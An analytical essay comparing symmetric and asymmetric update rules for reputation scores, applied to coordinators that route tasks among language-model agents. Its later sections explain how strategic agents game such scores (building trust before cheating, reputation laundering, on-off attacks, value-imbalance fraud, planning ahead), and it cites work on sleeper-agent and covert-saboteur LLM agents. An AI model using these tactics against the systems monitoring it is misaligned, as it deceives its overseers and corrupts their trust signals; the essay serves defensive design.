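# Symmetric and asymmetric update rules for trust and reputation, for strategic agents and for fixed-policy models

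## What a reputation score is for

A reputation system collects reports of how an agent (a person, firm or program) has behaved and turns them into a score that others can consult before dealing with that agent. On the auction site eBay, for example, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and anyone can look up a trader's past ratings. Dellarocas (2003), in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, reports that 89% of buyer-seller pairs in a five-month eBay dataset traded only once. Few traders had personal experience of the other side, so they relied on the public record instead.

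Programs built on language models now pass work to one another, and their designers have adopted reputation scores as well. In one such system, a coordinator program receives requests and sends each one to a separate agent for writing code, retrieving documents or analysing data. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) describe such a router in *Position*. After each task the coordinator records a success or a failure, depending for instance on whether the code passed a check or the user accepted the answer. Because it cannot see inside the agents, it has only this record to judge them by. The update rule is the formula that calculates an agent's new score from its old score and the new outcome.

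An update rule is symmetric if it gives a failure the same weight as a success, and asymmetric if it gives a failure more. The failure weight, ω, is the weight of a failure divided by the weight of a success, so ω = 1 for a symmetric rule and ω > 1 for an asymmetric one. Which rule a coordinator should use depends on what the score is for.

### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a symmetric rule for electronic commerce that designers still use. The coordinator starts every agent with one imagined success and one imagined failure, adds each real outcome as it comes in, and takes the share of successes in the total. After r successes and s failures,

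score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A new agent has a score of 1/2. After seven successes and one failure, the score is 8/10, or 0.8. The imagined success and failure keep a short record from producing an extreme score. After a single success, for example, the score is 2/3, while the raw share of successes is 1. Including these imagined outcomes is equivalent to having the coordinator start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a beta distribution over the possible rates, and the score is the mean of that distribution.

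The mean doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A record of 7 successes and 1 failure gives a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, while 79 successes and 19 failures give the same mean with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

The score estimates the success rate p, the true long-run share of tasks of a given kind that the agent gets right. Suppose p is 0.9 for the code agent. Nine successes in ten tasks give a score of 0.83, ninety in a hundred give 0.89, and with more tasks the score approaches 0.9. The kind of task matters because an agent that succeeds on 90% of short scripts may succeed on 60% of database migrations, and a score that pools the two will change with the mix of tasks even if the agent stays the same. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, points out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple,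 low-risk work. Jøsang and Ismail offer a partial remedy in which feedback on a valuable transaction can carry more weight than feedback on a trivial one. The extra weight applies to good and bad outcomes alike, so the rule remains symmetric.

Agents also change, for example when an operator replaces the underlying model. To keep up, the coordinator can multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, a number below 1, before it adds each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome counts for a little less than half after seven further tasks, and the accumulated evidence never exceeds the equivalent of ten outcomes. The score of an agent that never fails therefore approaches 11/12, about 0.92, rather than 1. With a factor of 0, where only the latest outcome counts, it cannot exceed 2/3. The code agent with p = 0.9 now has a long-run score, the value around which its score settles, of about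 0.83. Its score is lower because real outcomes fade and the two imagined ones do not, not because the rule penalises failure. This pulls every score towards 0.5, so an agent with p = 0.1 gains as much as the code agent loses.

Another useful scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p, because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose the coordinator thinks a piece of code is equally likely to be right or wrong, and runs a test that right code passes three times as often as wrong code. A pass changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A pass on another independent test of the same strength gives 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. The first pass raises the probability by 0.25 and the second by 0.15, but each raises the log-odds by 1.10. In log-odds, 0.9 is further from 0.99 than from 0.5. Evidence adds up this way only if it is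 independent, and Papamarkou and colleagues warn that repeated outputs from one underlying model tend to share their errors.

The beta rule works with present language models. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated over twenty successive games while one of them covertly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game, every agent counted the positive and negative things it had observed about the others, and ordinary code turned the counts into beta scores with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and no extra weight on failures. For the two models at the centre of the study, in its main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in more than 89% of assessments under every condition. Honest agents ended with scores of roughly 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, so a symmetric rule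 was enough to tell them apart. But identifying the saboteur did not ensure good decisions. The scores alone did not reliably produce more agreements, and in some settings the agents did better once they also had instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

### Signalling and sanctioning

Reputation systems have two purposes. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) write in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that these systems help participants decide whom to trust, and also encourage trustworthy behaviour and deter dishonesty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the same two purposes for AI agents, where reputation predicts an agent's reliability from its past and gives it an incentive to be reliable, because a damaged reputation reduces its future earnings.

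Hazard and Singh, in *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, call these two jobs signalling and sanctioning. Signalling concerns capabilities, or what an agent can do, and the right tool for it is statistics on the agent's past behaviour. Sanctioning concerns preferences, or what an agent will do when it has a choice. The right tool for that is game theory, which the designer uses to work out which behaviour benefits an agent once every party foresees the consequences. Their example for signalling is a high-volume web service with fixed offerings and limited bandwidth, which behaves nearly the same way for every customer. A customer gains by measuring such services and picking the better one. Their example for sanctioning is a small reseller with full control over each sale. Such resellers are interchangeable, and the customer gains by arranging the deal so that honest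 delivery is in the reseller's interest.

Signalling and deterrence need different measures of success. Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions, which suits signalling. A deterrent succeeds when it prevents misconduct, and it can do this even if its scores don't estimate anything accurately.

Hazard and Singh stress that cases of pure signalling or pure sanctioning are rare. For example, a manufacturer may have earned its reputation through tight quality control, and new managers may then gradually loosen the controls to raise the profit margin while staying ahead of competitors. Hazard and Singh also propose a way to measure the mixture, using an example in which two sellers offer laptops they claim to have refurbished and the buyer cannot check. They calculate how much money for each party depends on whom it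 deals with, and how much depends on how the parties behave. The averages are $133 and $167, so the market is about 44% signalling and 56% sanctioning. These figures depend on invented prices, but the same method can show whether signalling or sanctioning matters more elsewhere, by comparing what is at stake in choosing an agent with what is at stake in the agent's own choices.

Even a symmetric score penalizes failure to some degree. If the coordinator sends less work to agents whose scores have dropped, an agent that fails loses future tasks, whether or not anyone meant to punish it. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) makes this point about markets, where buyers who have no wish to retaliate still avoid a seller after a bad outcome because they now think poor quality is more likely. The case for weighting failures more heavily than successes therefore has to rest on what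 the additional penalty achieves beyond this loss of business.

### Strategic and fixed-policy agents

Economists make a matching distinction between kinds of seller. In what Bar-Isaac and Tadelis call pure hidden information, sellers differ in ability and can't control the outcome, so buyers can only learn how able each seller is. Their example is the film *Gigli*, whose quality was fixed once it was finished, so bad reviews can't improve it. In pure hidden action, all sellers have the same ability but decide how hard to try, and a good reputation is the buyers' expectation that a seller will keep trying because slacking would lose it trade. Most sellers combine the two. A consultant, for example, has a certain talent and also decides how much effort to put in.

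The coordinator's agents can similarly be distinguished by whether their behaviour depends on the score. A strategic agent chooses its behaviour based on how it will affect its score and later rewards. A fixed-policy agent's chance of success on a given task does not depend on its score or the update rule. In principle, the coordinator could tell which kind an agent is by giving it the same tasks under a different score or a harsher rule and checking whether its success rate changes.

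Jøsang and Ismail describe a fraud that shows how a strategic agent can exploit a reputation system. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had already built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The sale fell through because the buyer grew suspicious. Past honest sales are weak evidence that the next sale will be honest if the seller made them to build a good rating.

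Some agents are easy to misclassify as strategic or fixed-policy. An agent whose success rate drifts because its tools have broken is not strategic on that account, since the change is not a response to its score. An agent with fixed skill that turns down hard tasks to protect its record is strategic in what it accepts, even though its chance of success on any one task stays the same. Freezing a trained language model's weights, the numbers inside it, does not by itself make an agent fixed-policy, because its score may appear in the text it reads and change what it does. If a company monitors its agent's score and repairs the agent when the score falls, the agent's success rate also responds to the score, through the company's repairs.

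### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

Writers on trust use the word "asymmetric" loosely, and an argument for one meaning can pass for an argument for another.

The parameter ω makes the score asymmetric by giving unequal weight to the evidence it counts. With ω = 3, one failure counts as three.

*Unequal movement of the score* occurs under symmetric rules too. The code agent has a score of 0.8 after seven successes and one failure. Another success would raise its score to 9/11, a gain of 0.018, while a failure would lower it to 8/11, a loss of 0.073. The fall is four times the rise, although both outcomes have a weight of 1. Under the beta rule without forgetting, the ratio of fall to rise always equals the current odds, score/(1−score). At a score of 0.9 a failure moves the score nine times as far as a success does, and at 0.2 a success moves it four times as far as a failure does. *Trust-Gated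 Capability Control* (2026), which describes a system for managing language-model agents, justifies a failure weight above 1 by saying that it makes trust fall faster than it rises, but the plain beta rule already does that for any agent with a score above one half.

*Unequal losses from wrong decisions* depend on the task. Suppose the coordinator gains 1 when a delegated task succeeds and loses L when it fails, compared with not delegating. Delegating is then better on average only if the chance of success exceeds L/(1+L). For a draft that someone will read over, L may be 1 and the threshold 0.5. For a change to a live database, L may be 9 and the threshold 0.9. An agent with a 0.8 chance of success at either task should get the draft but not the database change. The coordinator can be as cautious as it likes by raising the threshold, without changing the agent's score. Papamarkou and colleagues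 build their router on this separation, keeping beliefs about each agent's competence apart from utilities and costs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise treats reputation as an agent's public history, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for each task. Raising ω because some failures do more harm builds that harm into the score, which then counts against the agent on low-risk tasks as well as dangerous ones.

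(Hoffman and colleagues use the same pair of words for something unrelated: in a "symmetric" system everyone sees one global score, and in an "asymmetric" one each participant holds its own view of the others.)

### The claim to be tested

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* calls the heavier penalty for failure "standard for safety-critical reputation". In its worked example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time under a failure weight of 3 has a long-run score of 0.75. If the agent is strategic, the heavier penalty may deter cheating, because the prospect of a steep and lasting loss can make cheating unprofitable. If the agent has a fixed policy, it will succeed 90% of the time under any rule, and the coordinator's score of 0.75 understates that rate.

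This suggests that the main reason to weight failures more heavily is to change behaviour, and that this reason no longer applies where behaviour cannot change. Another reason, unrelated to incentives, is that failures can be missing from the record. Jøsang and Ismail note that negative feedback is hard to elicit, and in the eBay data that Dellarocas summarises, buyers commented on only about half of their purchases and 99.1% of those comments were positive. If half of all failures go unrecorded while every success is logged, counting each recorded failure twice brings the estimate back to the true rate. A coordinator whose checks catch every failure does not need this correction.

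## How asymmetric update rules are built

Designers make a failure count for more than a success in three common ways. They multiply each failure by a weight greater than one before adding it to the record, they move the score down in larger steps than they move it up, or they deduct more points for a failure than they award for a success. Two systems that use the same 3 to 1 ratio can still give the same agent very different scores.

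### Weighted counts

The smallest change to the beta rule multiplies each failure by ω. After r successes and s failures,

score = (r + 1) / (r + ωs + 2).

Setting ω = 1 gives Jøsang and Ismail's symmetric rule. If an agent has nine successes, then one failure, then nine more successes, the first nine bring its score to 10/11 (0.909) for any ω. The failure lowers the score to 10/12 (0.833) if ω = 1 and to 10/14 (0.714) if ω = 3. After the last nine successes, the score is 19/21 (0.905) if ω = 1 and 19/23 (0.826) if ω = 3.

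The agent needs ten successes to get back to 0.909 after the failure under the symmetric rule, and thirty with ω = 3. In general, the number of successes needed to make up for one failure is ω times the agent's odds before it, score/(1−score). An agent with a high score therefore needs many successes to recover even when ω = 1.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* combines the failure weight with a forgetting factor. The two imagined starting outcomes fade along with the real ones. With a factor of 0.9 and ω = 3, starting from one success and one failure, the same record gives 0.944, then 0.636, then 0.866. The fall is deeper than without forgetting because the earlier successes have partly faded and offset less of the failure. The recovery is faster because the failure fades too.

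*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect teams of language-model agents from sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them malicious. It uses weighted counts without forgetting. A screening model, helped in doubtful cases by a jury of other agents, judges whether each instruction is safe. A safe verdict adds to the agent's positive count, and an unsafe one adds a much larger amount to its negative count. Both amounts are also multiplied by a factor that grows with the importance of the task. When an agent's score drops below about 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and replaces it with a clean replica.

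Li and colleagues write that one malicious action can make trust collapse, but this depends on how long the agent has behaved well, because old successes keep their full weight. After 100 safe verdicts on equally important tasks, a single unsafe verdict would push the score below 0.3 only if the failure weight exceeded 230.

### Moving averages with two speeds

A moving average stores only the current score. A success closes a fixed fraction u of the gap between the score and 1, and a failure removes a fixed fraction d of the score:

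after a success, new score = score + u × (1 − score)

after a failure, new score = score − d × score

The rule is symmetric if u = d and asymmetric if d is larger. The symmetric version is closely related to the beta rule with forgetting. If the beta rule multiplies every count by 0.9 at each step, the total evidence settles at ten outcomes, and each new outcome then moves the score exactly as a moving average with u = d = 0.1 would.

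*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) is a collection of twenty simulated environments for training and comparing learning agents that have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. The environments that model trust use a two-speed average with u = 0.10 and d = 0.30. The difference between a partner's level of cooperation and a baseline is converted into a graded signal between −1 and 1, which scales the size of each step. At full strength, steady cooperation raises trust from 0.2 to nearly 1 in about 60 steps, and steady defection lowers it from 1 to nearly 0 in about 15. A second, slower score, which Pant and Yu call reputation, smooths the trust score over time.

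An older rule looks like a two-speed average but behaves differently. Yu and Singh (2000), in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, designed it for online communities in which software agents answer questions for their users and refer one another to experts. Their scores run from −1 to 1, and newcomers start at 0. A success contributes a positive amount α, a failure contributes a negative amount β, and β must be the larger of the two in size. Salehi-Abari and White, in *The Relationship of Trust, Demand, and Utility*, restate the rule as four cases for a current score T:

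- T positive, success: T + α(1 − T)
- T negative, failure: T + β(1 + T)
- T positive, failure: (T + β) / (1 − min(|T|, |β|))
- T negative, success: (T + α) / (1 − min(|T|, |α|))

A score of exactly 0 becomes α after a success or β after a failure. When an outcome agrees with the sign of the score, the rule takes an ordinary moving-average step towards 1 or −1. When an agent with a positive score T fails, the division makes the score fall by |β|(1 − T)/(1 − |β|), as long as T is larger than |β|. This drop shrinks as T approaches 1. With α = 0.1 and β = −0.3, which are among the values that Yu and Singh plot, a failure takes an agent from 0.50 to 0.29, but from 0.99 only to 0.986.

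The four cases amount to adding up evidence on a logarithmic scale. For a positive score, −ln(1 − T) rises by 0.105 with each success and falls by 0.357 with each failure, so a failure cancels about 3.4 successes at any level of trust. The order of the outcomes does not affect the final score, unlike in a two-speed average, where a recent failure weighs more than an old one.

Yu and Singh wanted to protect people from agents that sometimes cheat, and held that reputation should be "hard to build up, but easy to tear down". They contrast their rule with an earlier model by Marsh, in which an agent could cheat a sizable fraction of the time while its reputation kept rising. Their rule reduces that fraction but doesn't eliminate the problem. With α = 0.1 and β = −0.3, an agent's reputation still climbs towards 1 if it fails less than about 23% of the time. With α = 0.05 and the same β, the limit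 is about 13%.

Yu and Singh's system also penalises failure outside the formula. An agent that meets a bad partner tells its neighbours, who lower their own ratings of that partner in proportion to how much they trust the agent. In Yu and Singh's description, a bad encounter is what starts this gossip. If news of good encounters spreads less, more observers learn of a failure than of a success, and the effective weight of failure is higher than α and β alone would make it.

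### Points between bounds

A points rule adds a fixed amount to a score for each success, subtracts a fixed amount for each failure, and keeps the score between a floor and a ceiling. In 2000, eBay used a similar but symmetric rule. As Yu and Singh describe it, the site added up ratings of +1, 0 and −1 from the previous six months, so a time window limited the total instead of a floor and a ceiling.

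Suppose a coordinator starts agents at 0.5, adds 0.05 for a success and deducts 0.15 for a failure, with scores capped at 1. These amounts don't depend on the current score, so the rule is easy to explain to the people it rates. But once an agent reaches 1, further successes don't change its score, so an agent with ten straight successes and one with a thousand both drop to 0.85 after a failure. The score is also a poor estimate of the success rate, because it drifts towards the ceiling for any agent that succeeds more than 75% of the time and towards the floor for any that succeeds less often.

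### The same record under each rule

The table compares all the rules on the record of nine successes, one failure and then nine more successes. Every agent starts at 0.5, and the four-case rule of Yu and Singh is shown on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the number of successes an agent needs to regain the score it had before its failure.

| Rule | After 9 successes | After the failure | After 9 more successes | Successes to recover |
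|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, ω = 1 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.905 | 10 |
| Beta, ω = 3 | 0.909 | 0.714 | 0.826 | 30 |
| Moving average, 0.10 up, 0.10 down | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.894 | 4 |
| Moving average, 0.10 up, 0.30 down | 0.806 | 0.564 | 0.831 | 8 |
| Four-case rule, α = 0.1, β = −0.3 | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.893 | 4 |
| Points, 0.05 up, 0.15 down | 0.950 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 3 |

The symmetric moving average treats failures and successes alike, and the four-case rule has a penalty three times its reward, yet the two give almost identical scores. The severity of a 3-to-1 ratio therefore depends on the kind of rule, so a designer who copies the ratio to another kind of rule does not get the same severity.

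The rules differ more after a longer record. If the failure comes after ninety successes instead of nine, the beta rule with ω = 3 lowers the score only from 0.989 to 0.958, because the long good record outweighs one failure. The two-speed average drops from almost 1 to 0.70, about as it would after forty successes. The four-case rule changes the score by less than 0.0001. These differences matter more than the nominal ratio to a coordinator worried about agents that behave well for a long time and then misbehave.

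### Unequal steps under a symmetric rule

Under the symmetric beta rule, the ratio of the drop after a failure to the rise after a success equals the current odds of success, however long the record. If the score is m after n outcomes, including the two imagined ones, a success raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 1) and a failure lowers it by m/(n + 1), so the ratio is m/(1 − m).

These unequal steps keep the score accurate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has nine successes for each failure, so nine small rises must balance one large fall. If the steps were equal, its score would drift above 0.9. The large fall also reflects how surprising a failure is. At a score of 0.9, the coordinator already expects a success, so a success tells it little.

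In a symmetric moving average, a failure at a score of 0.9 also moves the score 9 times as far as a success. A two-speed average multiplies this ratio by d/u, which makes it 27 with Coopetition-Gym's values. The beta rule with ω = 3 approaches 27 as the record grows.

A score can therefore fall fast from high trust even under a symmetric rule. An outside observer can estimate how heavily the system weights failures by dividing the ratio of fall to rise by the current odds. A ratio of 9 at a score of 0.9 implies equal weights, while the same ratio at 0.75 implies a failure weight of about 3. The comparison is simplest at 0.5, where a symmetric rule moves the score equally far in both directions.

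Field data from eBay should be read with the same caution. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a finding that a seller's first negative feedback causes a sharp drop in sales, as support for making reputation easier to lose than to gain. But buyers who weighed all outcomes equally could well react strongly to the first complaint. For a seller with 99 good sales and no bad ones, one bad sale nearly doubles the estimated risk of failure under the symmetric beta rule, from 1.0% to 2.0%, while a second raises it only to 2.9%. The same data showed that later complaints arrived faster than the first, but this concerns how sellers or buyers behave rather than how anyone updates a score.

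### Is trust easier to destroy than to create?

Much of the case for asymmetric rules is based on human psychology. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a study of trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant, which the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1993. Participants read 45 statements about the plant, some good (the managers keep careful records) and some bad (inspectors find the records poor). The bad statements lowered trust more than the good ones raised it. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle, by which people build trust slowly and a single mishap can destroy it.

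An unbiased learner could show a large asymmetry of this kind. Under the beta rule, someone who expects the managers to do the right thing 95% of the time should react nineteen times as strongly to a lapse as to a routine success. It is hard to say how much of Slovic's result this explains, because a trust rating is not an estimated success rate. Eiser and White found in two postal surveys that people place little trust in business, but someone who distrusts a power company may still expect most of its working days to pass without incident.

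Bad news can also be more informative than good news, whatever the starting level of trust. Suppose a well-run plant passes 99% of its inspections and a badly run one passes 90%. A pass is 1.1 times as likely at the well-run plant, while a failure is ten times as likely at the badly run one. A pass therefore adds 0.095 to the log-odds that the plant is well run, and a failure subtracts 2.30, 24 times as much.

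The inspection example also shows a good reason to use unequal weights that is unrelated to bias or punishment. If a score is the probability that an agent belongs to a reliable type, and reliable agents rarely fail, a failure should count for more than a success. How much more depends on how often each type fails. A score that estimates the agent's success rate doesn't need unequal weights.

Later studies show that the asymmetry varies with what people already believe. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which the effect of news depended on both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events again had more effect overall, but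 people with clear views mostly interpreted events to fit them. Under the beta rule, a trusting person should instead find bad news the most surprising and react to it most. A larger ω would not reproduce the pattern either, because it increases the weight of bad news for supporters and opponents alike.

Poortinga and Pidgeon found that negative events still had more effect than positive ones among people with intermediate attitudes. If an intermediate attitude corresponds to a score near 0.5, equal weights would move the score equally in either direction, so the starting level does not explain this difference. People may give bad news too much weight, or the negative items in the survey may have been more informative.

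*Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023) comes closer to measuring the remainder. Chinese students chose between a safe payment of 10 yuan and a gamble that paid either 15 yuan each to the student and a partner, or 8 yuan to the student and 22 to the partner. Some students were told that the partner would choose the gamble's outcome, and others that a random draw would decide it. Each student estimated the chance of the equal split, saw one outcome, and estimated the chance again.

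The first estimates averaged between 0.55 and 0.58, so under a symmetric beta rule bad news should move them 1.2 to 1.4 times as far as good news. When the partner chose the split, a fair one raised the estimate by 0.03 on average and an unfair one lowered it by 0.11, almost four times as much. Dividing this by the expected ratio gives a failure weight of roughly 3. That figure comes from groups of about 35 people whose responses varied widely, and an unfair choice may also reveal more about a person than a fair one does. When a random draw decided the split, the estimates barely moved in either direction. In a second experiment, 148 students read about an outcome instead of experiencing one, and good and bad information had effects of similar size.

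Other results contradict the asymmetry principle. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, participants repeatedly invested money with one partner who returned a lot and another who returned little, until both switched to a middling return. Participants then invested more with the formerly bad partner but no less with the formerly good one. Eiser and White add that broad policies affect trust more than single events do, and that one type of error by an expert can raise it. They conclude that trust is easier to improve than the principle suggests.

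### The reasons behind current designs

Pant and Yu justify their 3:1 ratio with a rule of thumb from research on human relationships, three good acts for every bad one. They describe 3:1 as within the range that studies of marriages, repeated games and product failures report. The earlier report that introduced their trust model, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), also presents simulations as support. Across 78,125 parameter settings, the ratio of loss to gain ranged from 1 to 9, with a median of 3, and the report concludes that asymmetry is inherent in the model. But the modeller sets both speeds in the update formula, so the spread of ratios may reflect only the range of speeds the modeller chose. It cannot show that 3 is the right ratio for people or for software.

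Prost designs a reputation system for scientific publishing on an open network, where generated papers are easy to produce, and wants authors to lose reputation more easily than they gain it. He bases this partly on the asymmetry principle, which he notes does not hold universally, and partly on the need to stop participants from building a reputation and then exploiting it. The same threat motivates the two systems for language-model agents. Li and colleagues weight unsafe acts heavily so that a sleeper agent cannot easily regain influence after it starts acting unsafely. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* also defends against sleeper agents, but its proof that a compromised agent loses access does not depend on the failure weight ω. The proof assumes that the agent's score on some essential check has already dropped, and ω affects how soon and how far that score falls.

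## How strategic agents exploit a symmetric score

A symmetric score estimates an agent's success rate well when the agent's past tasks are a fair sample of its future ones. A strategic agent can make the sample unfair by building a good record before it cheats, as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay did. Researchers have described several such patterns, which differ in when the agent cheats and whether it stays afterwards.

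### Building trust and spending it

*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) simulates an attacker among 400 users who tell one another about their dealings with it. Each user gives equal weight to the good deals and the cheats they have heard of, and refuses further business once the cheats outnumber the good deals by more than four. When a very fast attacker mixed good deals and cheats at random, each good deal let it cheat about one more time. On average, it cheated 64.22 more times with 64 good deals than with none, and 255.95 more times with 256. If users counted each cheat three times, the attacker would need three good deals for each additional cheat.

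The order of the actions mattered far more. The attacker did best by completing all its good deals, waiting until every user had heard of them, and then cheating faster than reports of it could spread. After 64 good deals, it could cheat each user up to 69 times, or 27,600 times across the network, and the fastest attackers came close to that number. Faster reporting would protect these users much better than a heavier penalty. If reports spread instantly, the same 64 deals would allow only 69 cheats in total, while a failure weight of 3 would lower the limit per user from 69 to 23, which still allows 9,200 across the network.

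An attacker may use up its reputation and then leave, which Sirur and Muller call an exit strategy. Such an attacker does not care how far its score falls afterwards.

### Cheating at a steady rate

An agent that plans to stay in the system can cheat occasionally and rebuild its score between cheats. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, by Salehi-Abari and White, models a con man who completes a fixed number of good deals, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. They tested this strategy against Yu and Singh's four-case rule with α = 0.05 and β = −0.5, which made the penalty ten times the reward. Over 400 interactions, con men who cheated after every 20, 30 or 40 good deals ended with high trust.

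With these settings, one failure cancels 13.5 successes on the rule's logarithmic scale, so a con man who completes at least 14 good deals per cheat gains trust overall. Mixing enough good acts with bad ones to keep a usable score is called reputation laundering, and no fixed penalty fully prevents it.

In Salehi-Abari and White's response, each cheat increases the trust an agent loses for the next one and reduces the trust it gains from a good deal. Good behaviour gradually restores the gain from good deals, but their formulas never reduce the penalty for cheating.

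They also give the example of a seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month, and keeps a score above 90%. A seller whose factory accidentally makes 2% of its microphones faulty would have the same record. A rule that uses only the number of good and bad outcomes must give both sellers the same score, however it weights failures. To tell them apart, a system needs other information, such as whether the faults fall on the most expensive orders. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) addresses this problem in wireless sensor networks with a scheme meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised misbehaviour.

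### Small honest jobs and one large fraud

In what Sirur and Muller call a value imbalance attack, an agent completes low-value jobs honestly and cheats on high-value ones. Suppose it completes 50 jobs worth $10 each and then cheats on one worth $2,000. Under the beta rule, its score is 0.981 when it receives the large job. The fraud lowers the score to 0.962 if ω = 1 and to 0.927 if ω = 3. Either way, the agent still looks reliable.

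Weighting each outcome by its value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, works much better here. The large failure then counts as much as 200 small ones and the score falls to 0.20, although the rule is still symmetric. None of these rules prevents the first fraud, because they all leave the score at 0.981 until it happens. To prevent it, the coordinator would have to keep a separate score for large jobs or set a higher threshold for them.

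### Alternating good and bad periods

A strategic agent can also exploit forgetting, because its bad periods fade from the record. Network security engineers call alternating between good and bad behaviour an on-off attack.

Suppose the coordinator uses the symmetric beta rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and delegates to agents that score at least 0.7. The forgetting factor limits the accumulated evidence to the equivalent of ten outcomes, so an agent with success rate p has a long-run average score of (10p + 1)/12. It can therefore cheat on about 26% of its tasks and still average 0.7.

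The coordinator can make failures fade more slowly than successes. If it multiplies the success count by 0.9 at each step and the failure count by 0.98, a failure takes about 34 tasks to lose half its weight, compared with about 7 for a success. The score drops no further after a first failure than it would under the symmetric rule, but it stays down longer. On average the record then holds 10p successes and 50(1 − p) failures, the same proportions that a failure weight of 5 would produce. In general, unequal forgetting acts in the long run like a failure weight of

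ω = (1 − forgetting factor for successes) / (1 − forgetting factor for failures).

The agent can now cheat on only about 7% of its tasks before its average score drops below 0.7. But an honest agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks also averages below 0.7 in the long run, at about 0.63.

### TrustGuard

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, designed a score in 2005 specifically against agents that alternate. It was meant for networks of computers that deal with one another without a central authority. The system divides time into periods and combines three quantities for each agent: the average rating in the current period, a weighted average of earlier periods (the history), and the difference between the two:

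score = a × current + b × history + c × (current − history)

The weight c is larger when the agent is doing worse than its history than when it is doing better. In one set of simulations, a was 0.2, b was 0.8, and c was 0.2 for falls and 0.05 for rises. With these values, an agent with a perfect history that starts failing at everything drops to 0.6 in the first period, while an agent with a history of complete failure that starts behaving perfectly rises only to 0.25.

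After collecting terms, an agent's score is 0.40 × current + 0.60 × history when it gets worse, and 0.25 × current + 0.75 × history when it improves. TrustGuard is therefore close to a two-speed average. The asymmetry is mild, because the 4 to 1 ratio between the values of c produces only a 1.6 to 1 ratio between the speeds. Srivatsa and colleagues intended the weight on falls to exceed the weight on history, but in these simulations they set it to 0.2, against 0.8 for history, so they tested a milder penalty than their design calls for.

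The penalty applies when an agent's current rating falls below its history, rather than to every failure. If an agent steadily succeeds 90% of the time, its current rating and its history are both about 0.9, so its score stays close to 0.9. With ten tasks in each period and a history of ten periods, chance variation lowers its average score by less than 0.01. With ω = 3, the same agent would score only 0.75. TrustGuard therefore does little against a con man who spreads his cheating evenly.

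Srivatsa and colleagues measure success by the cost to the cheater, defined as the long-run average of the agent's actual behaviour (the share of transactions it carries out honestly) minus its score. The agent adds to this cost while it rebuilds trust, because it behaves better than its score suggests. It reduces the cost while it cheats, relying on an old score that is better than its current behaviour.

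In the simulated network of 1,024 computers, cheaters switched between good and bad behaviour every 10 periods. The penalties they incurred with memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. With a memory of 5 periods, each bad spell dropped out of the record before the next good spell ended, but with a memory of 15 it did not. The ratio does not reflect memory length alone, because Srivatsa and colleagues also changed a and b, to 0.1 and 0.9 for the longest memory. A simpler score without TrustGuard's safeguards imposed almost no penalty at any memory length.

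TrustGuard reports no simulation that keeps its formula but sets the two values of c equal, so the results do not show directly how much the heavier weight on falls contributed. Part of the answer follows from the formula. If the history is a plain average and c is the same for rises and falls, the average score over each cycle equals the agent's average behaviour, and the cost is zero for any memory length. A longer memory can raise the cost only if the score also treats good and bad behaviour unequally, either through c or through a history that gives bad periods extra weight, which TrustGuard also allows.

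The same calculation shows a weakness in the measure. It gives a cost of zero both to a symmetric score that follows every change at once, which would protect users well, and to one that stays at 0.5 throughout, which would not protect them at all. It gives a high cost to a score that underrates everyone. Srivatsa and colleagues add a separate requirement that good agents score close to 1, but they define a good agent as one that consistently behaves well, so the requirement barely constrains the score of an honest agent that often makes mistakes.

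An attacker can also exploit the length of a score's memory. Srivatsa and colleagues note that a cheater who knew the memory covered 5 periods would switch between good and bad behaviour every 5 periods to minimise effort. With a memory of 10 periods, an agent that had misbehaved for 100 periods regained its reputation in 10. The researchers propose storing older periods in less and less detail, so that eight numbers can summarise the last 256 periods.

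### Attackers that plan ahead

A rule that defeats regular switching may fail against other strategies. Choo, Jiang and Yu argue in *COMPARS* that a fair comparison should test each reputation system against the best attack on that system. They simulated a market in which a dishonest seller earned twice as much from cheating as from an honest sale, and earned more from either when its score was high. Before each sale, the seller simulated possible outcomes of its next few transactions and chose the most profitable action. Sellers that looked further ahead reached their profit target in fewer transactions.

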